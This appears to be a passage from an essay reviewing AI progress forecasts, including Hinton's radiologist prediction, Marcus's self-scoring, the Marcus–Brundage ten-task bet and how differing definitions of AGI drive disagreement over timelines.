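Hinton's prediction about radiologists is hard to score. Marcus (2024), reviewing his own 2022 article in *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*, says that Hinton expected deep learning to replace radiologists and that it hadn't replaced one. Hinton's forecast was that deep learning would read images better than radiologists, but his advice to stop training them makes little sense unless he also expected the jobs to disappear. In 2025 he told the New York Times that he had meant only image analysis,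 and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. Radiologists also consult with other doctors, talk to patients and perform procedures, so faster image reading doesn't eliminate the job.

Marcus's assessment of his own predictions is less convincing. He marks nearly every item "still true", but many of them, such as the claim that machines are "a long way" from understanding language, have no date and no agreed test. He also says that driverless cars still had "no commercial rollout", although Waymo was already selling driverless rides in Phoenix and San Francisco at the time. His prediction about ten tasks deserves more credit because it has a number and a deadline.

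Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, an Epoch researcher, had bet against people who expected AGI soon. One of the two later wrote, in a comment on *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, that they would very likely lose and that "my AI timelines were simply too long". A commenter on the bet who worked with robots had predicted that by 2030 no AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad and no robot would reliably wash the dishes and put them away at human speed. Models reached the gold standard in 2025, but the prediction about dishes still looks reasonable.

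Forecasters have often been too pessimistic about test scores and too optimistic about machines taking over whole jobs. Even Amodei's prediction about code fits this pattern. It was more than a year after he made it that Anthropic, the company he runs, reported that AI was writing over 80% of its code. There are exceptions, such as a METR researcher who was slightly too optimistic about test scores in 2025. The same researcher predicted that the longest 50% time horizon in 2026 would be 24 hours, but by March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, considered that too low.

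Brooks, the roboticist who doubted that intelligent machines need a world model, has scored his own 2018 predictions every January. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) includes a section on what he missed in 2018. He is now retiring the original tables, and explains in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026) that few of the dated events are left and that many things have gone in directions nobody expected.

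### The bets still open

The ten tasks in Marcus's prediction come from a bet that Marcus and Brundage made on 30 December 2024. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had just left OpenAI, wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. The tasks are:

1. Follow a new film and explain its plot and characters.
2. Do the same for a new novel.
3. Write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts.
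4. Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description.
7. Write books that could win a Pulitzer Prize.
8. Write a screenplay that could win an Oscar.
9. Make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize.
10. Translate written mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check.

For tasks 7 to 9 the AI must work with little or no human help. If Brundage wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity, and if Brundage loses, Brundage gives $20,000. At those odds Brundage needs to be more than 91% sure of winning for the bet to be worth taking financially. Both agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality. They left out physical tasks such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen.

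*2025 in AI predictions* judged that AI could perhaps do the reading task at the end of 2025, but not four of the ten. Astra's success on the ARC games and OpenAI's formal proofs have since brought tasks 4 and 10 closer. But the bet requires more than either, because the AI must handle almost any new game and translate all 20 test papers. Brundage loses if AI fails more than two tasks. If it can write neither the prize-winning books nor the screenplay, it must do everything else on the list, including making the Nobel-worthy discovery.

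In 2025, three years after betting against fast progress, Besiroglu bet the mathematician Daniel Litt that within five years AI would produce number theory papers good enough for a top journal, at a cost of at most $100,000 each. The odds were three to one in his favour, so he needs only a 25% chance of winning to break even on average.

### Reading the same record in opposite ways

Chen and colleagues argue that general intelligence has already arrived, citing conversation and expert performance as evidence. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, agrees, but R&D World (2026) notes that his standard was modest. His example was an AI agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars, and he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. Marcus could accept both of Huang's statements and still deny that this is AGI.

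Others expect AGI soon. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in 2026 that he was "70 to 80% there" and expected AGI within a couple of years, though with uneven abilities. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in May that AGI was possible within five years (The Decoder, *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*, 2026). His standard is much higher than Huang's. In 2025 he said that an AGI should be able to invent a theory like relativity from what Einstein knew at the time. By that test, proving any number of other people's conjectures wouldn't be enough.

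Marcus thinks AGI is not close. In a lecture at the Royal Society in October 2025, he called language models "deeply flawed imitators" and said he had heard for 25 years that a little more data would fix their problems. He wants systems with several specialized parts, and doubts that AGI is the right goal for now. LeCun says current language models aren't intelligent, because he judges intelligence by how a system handles problems it wasn't trained on. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has praised Marcus's criticism of language models. But Sutton wants machines that learn from their own experience, and LeCun wants networks that learn from video, so neither is arguing for a return to symbolic AI.

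These groups mostly agree about what has happened. People who expect AGI soon point to failures that critics published and later models overcame, as in Alexander's bet on pictures. Yudkowsky, a critic of the AI companies, admitted that the approach had gone further than he expected. Sceptics point to the promised dates that passed, and to systems that still make mistakes no competent person would make. Both patterns are real, but neither shows when a machine will be able to do a whole job.

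### How much is definition?

Oriol Vinyals, who helps lead Google's Gemini models, says he would probably have called today's models AGI if he had seen them seven years ago. But he thinks they still can't learn from experience or make real breakthroughs. LeCun would agree that something like this is missing. Whether to call today's models intelligent depends on how one defines the word.

Definitions probably account for much of the disagreement over dates. The 56-year gap in the AI Impacts survey came from a change of wording. In the Cybernews survey, 22.3% of researchers said AGI exists, under a definition that required only the level of a well-trained person over a wide range of tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute set a much higher standard and got a median of 2050. These two surveys asked different people, so the wording can't explain the whole difference. FutureSearch (2026) tried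 to compare forecasters using one definition, the automation of most purely cognitive work, but acknowledged that some of their forecasts fit the definition only loosely.

But some of the disagreement is about facts, and at least some forecasters will turn out to be wrong however intelligence is defined. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expects AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2030, and its median superforecaster by 2028. Sutton predicted in 2025 that language models would not stay at the leading edge of AI for more than a decade. The researcher Andrew Ng thinks AI that can do any intellectual task is decades away or longer, while Hassabis says five years is possible.

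The prediction in the AAAI survey is harder to test, because "current approaches" keep changing. Suppose in 2029 a neural network learns continually on the job and does most office work well. One respondent could say that scaling had worked, because the network was still trained by backpropagation, only with far more computing power. Another could say that continual learning was the missing breakthrough. The survey didn't define how new a method would have to be to count as a different approach.
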